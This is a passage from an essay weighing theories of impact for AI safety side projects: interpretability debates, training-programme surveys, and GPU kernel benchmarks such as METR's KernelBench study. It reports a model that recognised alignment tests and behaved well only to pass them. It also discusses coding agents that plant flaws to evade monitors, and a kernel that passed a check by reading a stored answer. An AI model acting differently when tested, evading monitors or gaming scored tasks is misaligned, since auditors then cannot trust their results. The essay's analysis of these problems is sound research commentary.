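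Shah preferred to use interpretability during training, which requires only that training without the tools would produce a deceptive model and training with them would not. He added that counting the steps isn't enough, because the probability of each also matters. Nanda preferred the opposite because he expected that training a model against a tool would break the tool. A year later, Shah wrote that he had undersold audits, because rivals who know that a developer examines its models carefully may worry less about what it will release and feel less need to race. He took a year to mention this route, which could change the comparison, so there is good reason to treat any list of routes as incomplete.

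Segerie went through almost all of Nanda's list and rejected most of it. His most frequent complaint was that interpretability was "not the most direct way" to achieve the stated goal, which is an objection about what would have happened anyway. One can try to convince officials that AI is dangerous by talking to them, and can check whether a model deceives people by testing its behaviour or reading the reasoning it writes out before answering. Nanda had suggested that interpretability could help predict future systems, and mentioned the discovery that models can suddenly gain an ability during training. Segerie replied that researchers had discovered this by testing the models' abilities, and that interpretability had only shown which internal parts appeared at the same time.

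A defender of interpretability can answer that one line of research might be second best for a dozen purposes and still be worth more than a specialised tool for any of them. Segerie anticipated this and argued that people who pursue many goals at once usually serve all of them badly. His argument is more persuasive for goals such as influencing regulators, for which other methods plainly exist, than for detecting deception in a model that has learned to behave well whenever someone tests it, because behavioural tests are then in doubt.

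Another commenter on Segerie's essay thought that mechanistic interpretability would be useful only if it could explain almost any randomly chosen part of a model very well. For a model with a trillion parameters, the full explanation might run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Published explanations covered hand-picked parts, and replacing those parts with their explanations typically made the model perform worse than a far smaller one. These are one person's rough estimates, but they give a numerical standard for success, which few entries on Nanda's list included.

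### From complete understanding to useful tasks

By late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had accepted much of this criticism. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and would work on specific problems on the way to safe artificial general intelligence. The broadcaster Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, described the most ambitious version of the original project as "probably dead".

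In the team's new method, researchers first choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI safe. They then choose a "proxy task", something they can measure on today's models that tracks progress towards the North Star. They check a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make them believe they had come closer to the North Star. They try the simplest methods first and invent new ones only when those fail.

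They reached this view partly through their own experience with sparse autoencoders, which Newgas had also tried to improve. For much of 2024, the team built better versions and measured how accurately each one reproduced a model's internal activity with a limited number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given score implied about safety, or how good it would have to be. The team learned more by testing predictions about practical use. For example, it had expected classifiers built on these features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders were still good at finding things that researchers hadn't thought to look for, but the team decided that this didn't justify so much of the field's effort.

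In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used a case from Anthropic to show what he wanted instead. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of bad behaviour had dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical option to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

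This chain is much more complete than the entries on Nanda's list. The harm is that a developer releases a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. The users were the model's auditors, who needed the result for an audit already under way. The counterfactual is fairly strong, since it is hard to write test scenarios realistic enough that a capable model can't recognise them. The weakest link is the size of the effect. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, and it could have caused some of the bad behaviour as a side effect. A more accurate audit also reduces risk only once someone acts on it.

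Proxy tasks can also mislead. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it thinks something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on a test and miss every serious attempt at deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy and the goal might diverge, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a critical review of the approach, says the team never explains how researchers would notice a divergence. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises the related concern that once a team has a metric to improve, it will stop trying to understand the model.

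### Existential risk and product safety

Because proxy tasks use present-day models, they also make it easy to lose track of which harm a project addresses. A researcher might begin with a threat model in which superintelligent systems deceive their makers and pursue plans over many years. She can't experiment on such systems, so she tests a current chatbot. She finds that it breaks a rule in an awkward scenario, and she develops a method that makes this rarer. The chatbot is now a better product, but she may have learned little about superintelligence. Some people in the field call this the projection problem.

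It affects the chain in two places, the first of which is the threat model. If a researcher gives a chatbot two conflicting goals and it sacrifices one of them, she may report that it schemed when it may only have reasoned through a badly specified task. In that case she has found an engineering fault, and the experiment is poor evidence about systems with lasting goals of their own. This criticism is fair when the experimenter wrote the scenario to produce the behaviour. It is less convincing as a general claim that current models lack the abilities required by the more alarming threat models, because abilities vary between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests well enough to invalidate the results, although Anthropic had not set out to make it do so.

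The projection problem also affects estimates of what would happen without charitable funding. Companies have commercial reasons to stop their products from embarrassing them, so they would do much of this work anyway. Safer products also sell better, and the income pays for more powerful models. Critics compare this with a charity that worries about future self-driving cars and pays to make the present ones safer. Its work prevents accidents, but it probably also puts more self-driving cars on the road.

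The invented student could easily make this mistake. Any company that sells a coding agent wants fewer bugs, so it has good reason to build a monitor for ordinary mistakes. It has less reason to prepare for an agent that knows about the monitor and designs flaws to evade it, at least until such an agent has cost somebody money. If the student tests her monitor only on ordinary bugs, her 20% estimate of the chance that nobody else would have built it is far too high. She can keep the project connected to her original threat model by testing the monitor against an agent that has seen how it works.

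Preventing ordinary bugs is still worthwhile, and it counts as safety research under the definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, since buggy software harms people too. But a donor paying to reduce existential risk should know whether the project is likely to do that or to prevent ordinary bugs.

### Research that finds its use later

Many researchers think it is a mistake to ask for a theory of impact in advance, at least for basic science. Richard Ngo, replying to Segerie, pointed out that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before understanding what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. He thought people in alignment too often reason backwards from the outcome they want, and too rarely follow the lines of enquiry that give useful feedback. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* said much the same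 about Newton and Darwin, and suspected that constant attention to impact steers people away from important discoveries. Nanda's own list includes a half-joking version of this view: how could it not help to understand the systems we are building?

Requiring a theory of impact may also reward people who are good at telling stories. Such theories are quick to write. Nanda wrote his list of 20 in one to three hours, by his own estimate, and later said he wasn't sure how much it helps to think about them from day to day, though he thought it better to have many in mind than to plan backwards from a single fragile one. If a selection committee gives points for a plausible chain, applicants will supply one, even when "I don't know yet" would be more honest.

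However, the historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because we remember Galileo, whose work turned out to matter, and have forgotten most of the people whose curiosity led nowhere. To know whether curiosity is a good bet, we would need to count both groups. Most progress may also come from modest improvements whose purpose was clear from the start, as another commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued. A third commenter observed that open-ended curiosity drove much of the progress in AI that now worries people, so it does not guarantee safety. Ngo himself agreed, based on Segerie's figures, that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

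More practically, a researcher can explore without knowing what the work will be good for, as long as she can say what she hopes to learn and when she will stop. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a procedure in which researchers start in a setting where useful phenomena are likely to turn up and explore for a fixed period (the team aims for two weeks). At the end, they look for a proxy task that would test what they think they have found, and move on if they can't find one. The test can be as simple as a prediction that might turn out wrong, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from behaving deceptively.

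The student could use this before she builds anything. She might spend two weeks reading code in which agents had planted flaws, with no theory about what she will find. She would then write down any patterns she noticed and use them to guess which of 50 new programs contain a planted flaw. If she does no better than chance, she drops the idea and has lost two weeks. If she does well, she has the beginnings of a monitor and a much better basis for her 30% estimate.

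Judging by his reply to Segerie, Shah works in a similar way. He doesn't usually choose his current work by reasoning far back from a distant goal. He looks for projects that extend what interpretability can do, and he likes to try the results on practical tasks because people who have misunderstood a model will fail at them. He also said he was less excited than before about manually analysing how a model performs one small algorithmic task, since this mostly reuses well-tested techniques. He could judge how much such a project would teach the field without tracing a full chain from it to reduced risk.

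A two-week limit would have made no sense for Darwin, and a few people should have room to spend years on a deep question with no obvious use. Small side projects are rarely attempts at that kind of science, so they lose little by stating a question and a stopping point. Uppishcase would have fitted this format well. Newgas could have asked whether he could adjust the emphasis on an instruction without spoiling the model's text, and limited himself to two methods, the number he tried.

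## How skill-building could reduce risk

A project whose results nobody will use can still reduce risk through the person who did it. Making the Game of Life run faster, for example, might have made Newgas a better engineer or given him something to show employers. Either could help him get a safety job or find collaborators. He might then do useful work that nobody else would have done, and that work might make some harm from AI less likely, though any of these steps can fail.

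Training programmes and careers advisers have gathered evidence on the earlier links. Most of it comes from surveys of people who took courses lasting weeks or months, so it is only loosely relevant to weekend projects. None of the surveys had a control group.

### From practice to skill

ARENA runs a five-week course in London that teaches machine learning for safety work. Participants pair up for exercises on neural networks, interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a system with rewards) and evaluations (tests of what a model can or will do). They spend the last week on a project of their own. They rate their own skills out of ten before the first day and again on the last. ARENA surveyed 27 people this way in autumn 2025, 29 in early 2026, and the 26 who finished the summer 2026 course.

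| | Autumn 2025 | Early 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | About 280 | About 370 | 571 |
| Participants surveyed | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Interpretability, before and after | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, before and after | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Evaluations, before and after | 4.2 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |
| Participants' estimate of the time to learn the same material alone | 10.8 weeks | 9.4 weeks | 9.6 weeks |
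| Control group | None | None | None |

Nearly everyone answered, so these averages don't reflect only satisfied participants. But they measure confidence, which can rise without skill. They can also understate progress. Some participants in the autumn 2025 course realised as they learned more that they had rated themselves too highly at the start.

Five weeks of full-time exercises probably taught participants something, and their ratings for specific tasks are more credible than their general ones. In summer 2026, their average confidence in building an agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, rose from 2.9 to 7.6. They had just spent a week on reinforcement learning, so they could judge fairly well whether they could build a working agent.

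The participants were guessing how long self-study would take, since they never tried it. Their estimates cover four weeks of teaching, so the course saved five to seven weeks if the guesses are right. One participant thought the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do the work at all. Someone planning a side project has to supply both, and many people who intend to teach themselves something never finish.

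Self-study looks much better for some skills than for others. In summer 2026, participants thought they could have learned the week's material on evaluations in 1.3 weeks alone, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning. The evaluations week covers Inspect, the testing framework Newgas practised with when he gave models the Harry Potter quiz. He therefore learned a skill that a safety programme teaches, and he probably lost little by learning it on his own.

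### From skill to a job

Employers seem to want evidence of what applicants can do. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) describes a survey that Barnes and Benjamin Todd carried out for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The 38 respondents led organisations that work on making advanced AI go well. They strongly emphasised publishing one's work, whether code, blog posts or videos, because this shows employers that an applicant is capable and energetic.

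BlueDot Impact, which runs free courses on AI safety, reports in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* that hiring managers wanted people who could lead work independently, and that "a few impressive projects" could demonstrate this as well as years of experience could. Its *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?* describes an excellent project as one of the strongest signals an applicant can send. Its guide for software engineers mentions several hiring managers who had made offers to candidates or fast-tracked them because of such a project.

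These accounts make it plausible that projects help, but we can't tell from them how much. Barnes gives no response rate. BlueDot gives no figures either, and it has an interest in projects being seen as useful because it runs a project course. Employers are also more likely to remember an applicant whose project impressed them than the applicants they turned down after skimming their projects.

Different kinds of project also demonstrate different abilities. The engineer in BlueDot's example can turn vague requirements into a working system. By that standard, Uppishcase may be better evidence of Newgas's abilities than the Game of Life, because it required him to decide what to build and how to tell whether it worked. Neither project would have helped with the vacancies Barnes's respondents found hardest to fill. The respondents were short of potential chiefs of staff, people with policy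 experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI.

Another project is worth less to someone who has already proved themselves. BlueDot Impact advises people with a strong portfolio to apply for jobs first and do a project later, because applicants often underestimate their experience. By the summer of 2025, Newgas had a place at MATS and a project with Redwood Research. His side projects could still have taught him something, but they can't have added much to the case for hiring him.

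The best way to check whether training leads to jobs is to follow people afterwards, and ARENA has little evidence of this kind. When the summer 2026 course ended, six of the 26 participants had full-time safety jobs lined up, but all six had received their offers before it began. Another six were going through hiring processes, and ARENA credits the course with two of these. Over the three courses, it claims credit for hiring processes involving at least five of 82 people, plus one part-time job. The number is small, but ARENA counted on the last day, when most people had had little time to apply for anything.

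In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which had ended between several months and about two years earlier. Of those who replied, 54% had got past a first round of interviews for a job. When MATS asked how it had helped them in hiring, 49% named research or technical skills and 38% named "legible career capital", meaning achievements that employers can easily recognise.

In a later MATS survey with 123 respondents, 32 alumni credited increased skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. According to the unsigned analysis of the survey, connections and credentials mattered more than skill, but that is true only if their counts are added together, since skill was the most common single answer. Still, someone working alone on a weekend project gets no reference and meets nobody, so the project offers at most some of what helped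 these alumni.

### Who would have got there anyway

Even a 100% placement rate would be weak evidence that a programme helps, because programmes pick people who were already likely to find jobs. ARENA admitted about one applicant in 20 in summer 2026. Eight of the 26 who finished already worked in AI safety or had come from a safety fellowship.

Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, says the program accepted about 15% of applicants and that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find anything better. He therefore argues that MATS should be compared with the path of a junior researcher who applies for funding, moves to a research hub and hopes to find a mentor there. This comparison is sensible, and it favors MATS if independent research is as lonely and slow as some alumni describe. But the strength of the rejected applicants also implies that if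 MATS had turned down any particular scholar, somebody nearly as good would have taken the place.

Seventeen people whom ARENA selected for its two 2026 courses couldn't attend, and they could serve as a small control group. They had passed the same tests and interviews as the participants, so ARENA could ask both groups a year later what they were doing. Seventeen people are too few for a precise answer, and whatever kept them away may also have affected their careers, but the comparison would be more informative than another round of satisfaction scores.

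### What trained people go on to do

In the 2024 survey, 78% of the MATS alumni who replied were working on alignment, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% independently. Only 72 alumni, or 46%, replied. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the roughly 85 others worked on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them did. It is probably somewhat below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to fill in its surveys.

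MATS has since claimed a similar figure for a larger group. In its call for applicants for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Another version of the call specifies that this figure covers people who graduated before 2025. Both versions are advertisements, and MATS doesn't explain in either how it calculated the figure. It is reasonable to believe that most MATS alumni stay in the field, but not that they stay because of MATS.

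Some trained people will work on capabilities, which could cancel part of the benefit. Only one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) chose "capabilities" in 2024, a figure MATS first published as 7% and then corrected. Including two alumni who replied late would raise it to three of 74 (4.1%). These numbers are reassuring, but the same caution about people who didn't reply applies. They also depend on how people classify themselves, because alumni on safety teams at large AI companies generally chose "alignment", and some chose both.

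Programmes can influence this outcome by choosing whom they admit, but nobody screens the people who do side projects. ARENA, for example, looks for applicants who are likely to pursue safety rather than general AI development, because the skills it teaches are useful for both.

The effect of a few people taking capabilities careers depends on how much one extra person changes each field. Dewi Erwan, BlueDot's chief executive, said in an interview listed by BlueDot Impact that two to three thousand people work full time on making AI go well. One more capable person should make more difference in that group than in the much larger industry that builds AI. Someone who thinks faster progress is itself the main danger could accept this and still worry, since on that view even a small acceleration is harmful.

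Even a safety job reduces risk only if the person does useful work in it. In the 2024 survey, 68% of MATS alumni had published alignment research during or since the programme, and 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without it. "Possibly" is a low bar, and the most common type of publication was a LessWrong post. A publication also needs its own theory of impact, including who would use it and what decision it might change, so counting publications doesn't test whether the work reduces risk.

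A few exceptional careers may account for much of the benefit. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus who leads the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks Apollo would almost certainly not exist without MATS, according to the call for applicants for summer 2026. If one founder among a hundred graduates matters more than all the others together, a survey of 26 or 72 people could easily miss the main effect of training or greatly overstate it.

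It is also unclear whether better technical skill leads to more useful work. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares fellows' application data with their mentors' later ratings. In three cohorts of 55 to 67 people, fellows who scored higher on a standard coding test got slightly lower ratings or about the same. Coding skill may still matter, because MATS had already rejected most of the weaker applicants, and among people who all code well, other qualities may decide who does the best research. The analysis is also unsigned and inconsistent. Application data explain under a quarter of the differences in ratings according to its text, but up to about a third according to its table.

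### What 80 hours of practice could be worth

An example with invented numbers shows how these uncertainties affect a project's value. Suppose a software engineer spends 80 hours on a skill-building project that raises her chance of getting a safety job from 20% to 22%. Assume that half of that gain makes no difference to the field, because someone equally good would have filled the job, and that the job lasts three years.

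0.02 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.03 years

At 2,000 working hours a year, she can expect 80 hours of practice to add 60 hours of safety work. If the project raised her chance to 24%, it would add 120 hours. The expected gain would equal the time spent practicing if her chance rose to just under 22.7%.

Nobody can observe differences this small in the surveys. To distinguish a 22% chance from a 20% chance by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 6,500 people who had done the project and 6,500 who hadn't. Anyone who is confident that a particular project was worth doing for career reasons is relying on judgement.

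The result is just as sensitive to how easily employers could have found someone else. The return would fall from 60 hours to 12 if an equally good applicant were available nine times in ten, and rise to 96 if one were available only one time in five. Junior posts are probably closer to the first case, because programmes turn away many able people. Posts that involve leading work independently are closer to the second, because hiring managers told BlueDot that people who can do this are hard to find. In both cases, though, the applicant she beats may find a different safety job. The field would then still gain someone, so the discount would be too large.

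The calculation leaves out the benefit to people who would have got the job anyway. If an engineer is already certain to spend three years in a safety job, and the project makes her 1% more productive, it adds 0.03 years of work, which is again 60 hours. This calculation is more relevant to Newgas, who had already begun working in the field. It also gives him a reason to practise skills he would use every week, since a skill he rarely needed would be unlikely to make him 1% more productive overall.

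The estimate can also include capabilities jobs. Suppose the project raises the engineer's chance of a capabilities job by the same two percentage points, half of that gain again makes no difference, and the job also lasts three years. If a year of capabilities work does a fifth as much harm as a year of safety work does good, her return falls from 60 hours to 48. If the harm and the good are equal, it falls to zero. This ratio affects the estimate more than almost any detail of the project.

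Finally, whether 80 hours of practice is worth 60 hours of safety work depends on what she would otherwise have done with the time, as it did for Newgas.

A project can also help someone decide what not to do. *AGI safety career advice* recommends concrete work with fast feedback to find out what one is good at and enjoys, and argues that being a great fit for a job matters more than most differences between safety jobs. If one person in 20 learned from an 80-hour project that she would hate a job she had planned to try for a year, the project would save an average of 100 hours per person. Her chance of getting a job doesn't reflect this benefit, and a project that puts her off the field might even look like a failure.

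### A safety project that teaches the same skill

If two projects teach the same skills, it makes sense to choose the one that might also help someone else. BlueDot Impact suggests three kinds of project that an experienced software engineer could complete in 20 to 40 hours. One is to fix known problems in tools that safety researchers use, as Anthony Duong did over a few weekends for TransformerLens, a library for interpretability. Another is to reproduce a published finding and add a small variation. The third is to make a paper's broken or poorly documented code usable for others.

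Suppose the engineer in the earlier example instead spends her 80 hours repairing a research tool and learns just as much. She still expects 60 hours of additional safety work over her career. There is also a 60% chance that the tool's maintainers accept her repair, which would save 50 researchers an hour each. That adds 30 expected hours, for a total of 90, which is now more than the 80 she spent.

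The comparison depends on her learning just as much from the repair, which is far from certain. A reader of BlueDot's guide pointed out that finding a paper broken enough to need help but not too broken to fix would require reading and understanding several, which could use up much of the time. If the search halved her improvement, the total would be 30 hours through her career and 30 through the repair, the same as she expected from the general project. A self-contained exercise can also teach more per hour because the learner chooses the difficulty and can check the answer.

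Most people could avoid the worst of this problem by asking a researcher what is broken, which takes an hour and may start a useful relationship. They should also leave time to share their work. BlueDot recommends spending at least a full day on the write-up and warns that work can't advance AI safety if nobody engages with it. It also advises beginners not to try too hard to be original, because learning which research questions are good takes months. Fixing something small that people use is therefore a more realistic goal than making a discovery.

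### Foundations first or a problem first

Advisers disagree about whether newcomers should study the general foundations of machine learning first or start with a real safety problem and learn whatever it requires. BlueDot Impact favours starting with a problem because it forces people to concentrate on the skills they need. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* similarly advises readers to work out which problems they want to solve before deciding what to learn. Someone who wants to study a model's internal activity needs more linear algebra than someone who wants to build test environments for coding agents.

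BlueDot Impact applies the same principle to careers. Its *About this blog* tells newcomers to start with a problem they want to solve rather than with the jobs that are open, and in November 2026 it published Li-Lian Ang's post *Don't just get a job, solve the problem*. This advice usefully corrects the calculation above, which treats getting a job as the goal. Of two equally employable people, the one who knows which problem she is trying to solve is more likely to notice when her job has stopped helping with it.

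Even BlueDot accepts that people need some foundations before they start a project. It recommends a project to people who can already write basic functions, read code and debug it, and tells everyone else to learn these skills first. So there is some minimum level of skill below which people working on a real problem mainly get frustrated, and the disagreement is about how high that minimum is. ARENA sets it higher. It selects people with solid programming skills, offers a week on the basics of neural networks, and gives participants three more weeks of exercises before their final projects.

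Foundational skills also stay useful longer than specialised techniques. ARENA observes that methods in AI safety can go from state of the art to obsolete within months. When the Google DeepMind team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, people who had specialised in improving them found some of their expertise less useful, while those who had learned how to train models and run careful experiments could apply these skills to the next topic. General knowledge therefore limits the loss from choosing the wrong problem, which beginners are particularly likely to do if they haven't yet developed the judgement that BlueDot describes.

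A few MATS alumni had regrets of this kind. One told MATS that they would probably have improved more as an engineer by staying in their machine-learning job, where the technical problems were harder. Another would have spent more time learning to code, but thought they would then have had to make up the missed research later. A third wished they had attended a year later, after gaining machine-learning skills through ARENA. These are three comments from 72 people, in response to a question about MATS's negative effects, so they show that the downside is real for some people but not that it is common.

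There is always more to learn about foundations, so someone can spend a year on mathematics and still feel unready. Working on a problem shows her which gaps matter and when she can stop. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* already warns readers to expect about a year of learning and job hunting. None of these sources compares people who began with foundations with similar people who began with a problem, so the advice rests on experience and argument.

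The best compromise is probably to learn foundations from safety material where possible. ARENA's participants learn how language models work by building a small one and reproducing results from well-known interpretability papers. They practise reinforcement learning using the methods companies use to make chatbots follow instructions. People who learn this way gain both general skills and some knowledge of the field. A project with no safety content needs a further justification, such as teaching an important skill more clearly or holding the attention of someone who would otherwise give up.

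### When AI writes much of the code

All of these estimates assume that the skills people practise will still be scarce when they look for work. That has become less certain for programming. Anthropic has said that its model Claude now writes most of the company's code. This is the company's own account, and people may still decide what to build, divide it into tasks and find the mistakes. But an engineer whose main advantage is writing correct code quickly has less to offer than before.

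Training has begun to reflect the use of AI to write code. In summer 2026, ways of working with coding agents were among the topics ARENA participants most often asked it to add. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists a post recommending that people "vibe-code" their research projects, which means describing what they want in ordinary language and having an AI write the program.

If an AI assistant cuts the engineer's project from 80 hours to 20, and the project still raises her chance of a job by two percentage points, she gets the same 60 hours of expected safety work for a quarter of the time. But the two-point gain is unlikely to last, because other applicants have the same assistants. A finished program used to show that the applicant could write one, but now an employer can't tell how much of it she understands, so it should impress them less. Her explanation of why she chose an experiment,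 what went wrong and how she checked the result may be better evidence, at least if the employer can question her about it.

Automation favours starting with a problem, because people can attempt realistic experiments before they have mastered the tools. But it is also a reason to learn some foundations first, because someone who has never trained a model may not notice that the AI has tested the model on its training data, which makes the results look much better than they are. They need enough knowledge to catch such errors, though perhaps less practice at writing code.

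Which parts of a project a learner should do by hand depends on her goal. If she wants to understand how a model learns, she should write the training code herself, even though an AI could do it faster. She can delegate that code if she wants to find out whether a safety method works, and spend the time checking the data and trying to prove the result wrong.

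## GPU kernel optimisation as a test case

In the Game of Life project, Newgas practised writing kernels, small programs that a graphics processor (GPU) runs in parallel. Whether kernel work is relevant to safety depends on who needs the faster kernel or needs to know how fast it can get.

### Why moving data limits speed

A programmer writes a kernel for one small piece of a job, such as one cell of a grid, and the GPU runs it on millions of pieces at once. The chip Newgas used, an Nvidia A40, divides the pieces among 84 processors. Its main memory can send the processors at most 696 gigabytes of data a second. The processors also have memories of their own. *More Accelerated Game of Life* (2025), Newgas's follow-up post, puts the speed of these memories at up to 67 terabytes a second, nearly 100 times as fast as the main memory. But they hold very little data and lose it when the kernel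 finishes.

Many steps in neural networks do so little arithmetic on each number that the processors spend most of their time waiting for data. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, a set of tasks that test whether language models can write kernels, includes a task that consists of a matrix multiplication followed by a division, a sum and a scaling. If these four operations run separately, each one writes its result to main memory and the next reads it back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fused all four into one kernel, which kept the intermediate results on the processors and ran about three times as fast.

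The Game of Life needs hardly any arithmetic. A cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours: a live cell survives if two or three of them are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Suppose that the grid has N cells and each takes up one byte. In an idealised version, a simple program updates the grid in ten separate passes, each of which reads the whole grid and writes a new one:

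10 × 2N = 20N bytes

A fused kernel reads each cell once, works out its new state and writes it, which moves 2N bytes. A cell is either dead or alive, so it can be stored in one bit instead of a byte. Reading and writing the packed grid then moves N/8 + N/8 = N/4 bytes. If memory traffic were the only limit, fusing would make the program 10 times as fast and packing would make it 8 times faster again, for a total speedup of 80 times.

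Newgas, writing as BorisTheBrave, measured the real times on a grid with 65,536 cells on each side, which takes up about 4 gigabytes at one byte per cell. The last row comes from his follow-up post.

| Version | Time per step | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch (a standard machine-learning library) | 223 ms | 1 |
| PyTorch with its automatic compiler | 38.1 ms | 6 |
| First CUDA kernel | 26 ms | 9 |
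| First Triton kernel | 22.5 ms | 10 |
| CUDA, several cells per thread | 14.7 ms | 15 |
| CUDA, 64 packed cells at a time | 1.84 ms | 121 |
| CUDA, packed, eight steps per trip to main memory | 0.68 ms | 328 |

The best fused kernel beat the idealised factor of 10 mostly because the PyTorch version moved more data than the idealised one. The PyTorch version performs 11 operations, six of which read two grids instead of one, so it moves about 28N bytes. The fused kernel moves 2N, which predicts a speed-up of 14, close to the 15 he measured. Packing then made the program 8 times as fast, exactly as predicted. But one of his packed kernels in Triton took 14.9 milliseconds, no faster than the unpacked CUDA version. He suspected that the extra work of handling individual bits had made arithmetic the new limit on speed.

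He had calculated that a packed step would take at least 1.4 milliseconds, because the whole grid had to travel from main memory and back. A reader pointed out that the grid didn't have to make this trip at every step. A kernel can load a patch of the grid and compute several steps in the fast memory before writing the result back. The patches have to overlap, because cells near the edge depend on neighbours outside the patch. With eight steps per trip, the time per step fell to about half the minimum he had calculated.

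Newgas had put off packing because he wanted practice with kernels like the ones typical in machine learning. ChatGPT wrote the 1.84-millisecond version.

### Measuring how far AI can automate AI research

Kernel optimisation has at least four possible links to safety: making safety experiments cheaper, measuring how far AI can automate AI research, detecting models that cheat on automatically scored tasks, and checking how computing hardware is used under an international agreement. The second link has the most evidence.

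If AI systems can do AI research, progress may become too fast for society to adapt. Several AI companies have safety policies that depend on how close their models are to doing such research, and legislators have considered similar rules. Applying such rules requires measuring this ability, and writing fast kernels is a part of AI research that is easy to score. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, therefore studied kernel writing in February 2025 and reported the results in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*.

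METR started from KernelBench, in which a model receives part of a neural network written in PyTorch and has to make it faster without changing its output. METR removed 45 of the 250 main tasks, including some whose outputs barely depended on the inputs, since a program could pass those by returning a stored answer. It also left out 20 harder tasks that require reading a large codebase, and added 14 based on more recent systems such as DeepSeek-V3. The resulting 219 tasks all involved running a model on a single H100 chip rather than training one.

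METR then built KernelAgent, a program that has a language model make eight attempts at a time, tests them, and bases new attempts on earlier ones, taking their speed into account. Most models got 300 attempts at each task, while the more expensive o1 got 40. METR kept the fastest correct kernel for each task and took the geometric mean of the speed-ups, which limits the effect of a few very large ones. If no attempt beat the original code, METR counted the speed-up as 1.

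The models in the original KernelBench experiments achieved a combined speed-up of only 1.05. With KernelAgent, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together reached 1.81. The newer o3-mini matched that on its own, and choosing the best kernel for each task from all four models gave 2.01. The largest speed-up on any task was 30. METR credited most of the improvement over the original experiments to the agent and better prompts. It also spent up to $35 on a task instead of about $1. Anyone relying on the original result would have thought these models almost useless for speeding up kernels.

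But METR stressed that its agents could not yet replace kernel engineers. The tasks began with unoptimised code, which is much easier to improve than the code large companies use, and METR had no human results for comparison. The agents also failed when METR asked them to adapt FlashAttention 2, a sophisticated kernel written by experts, to new constraints. METR estimated that leading companies spend about five engineer-years optimising each model design, roughly 100,000 times the resources the agents used.

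METR published the tasks and the best kernels but withheld KernelAgent's source code as a precaution. It thought even the full code was unlikely to help the leading companies, and employees at several of them privately confirmed that METR's work was far behind their own. METR expected any acceleration to be small and to come mainly from independent developers and researchers.

METR's theory of impact is missing a step between faster kernels and faster research. Companies could automate all their kernel work and still be held up by a shortage of chips or good ideas. For the measurement to have an impact, someone also has to act on it, for example by tightening security once models pass a threshold.

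Later work has made the measurement stricter. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* fixed trivial tasks and unsuitable problem sizes after feedback from METR and others. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) switched on a standard hardware feature that speeds up the original PyTorch code, and added hidden tests. GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which means its kernels were, on average, slower than the code they were meant to replace. However, the models had to write each kernel without testing and revising it, so the result is weak evidence about an agent like METR's.

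*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) took its tasks from kernels running in a real computing cluster, weighted each task by importance, and scored the generated kernels against the limits of the hardware. The best of six general coding agents scored only 0.107. The researchers' own specialised agent did far better, and its kernels outperformed some hand-tuned ones already in use.

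*D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) made the comparison with expert code that METR had lacked. It gave five models 26 tasks taken from widely used software and let them test and revise their kernels over 350 turns. On a scale where an early attempt by another model scores 1, the expert kernels scored 2.33. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.68, so its kernels were about 15 per cent faster than the experts' on average, while the other four models scored between 1.16 and 1.38. The comparison probably favours Astra, because the experts had written their kernels for general use and weren't competing on these tasks. Still, 20 months earlier, METR's agents had been unable to adapt a single expert kernel.

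### The same skill in two projects

METR needed much the same knowledge that Newgas was practising. For example, its staff noticed that one kernel was implausibly fast and concluded that the kernel had read the correct answer from memory the reference program had just used. Someone who didn't know how fast the kernel could run might have reported the result as a success.

METR measured speed to find out what AI systems can do, so a result of 1.05 would have been as informative as 2.01. Newgas wanted to learn how to make a program fast. If his best kernel had taken 10 milliseconds, nobody would have learned anything different about AI.

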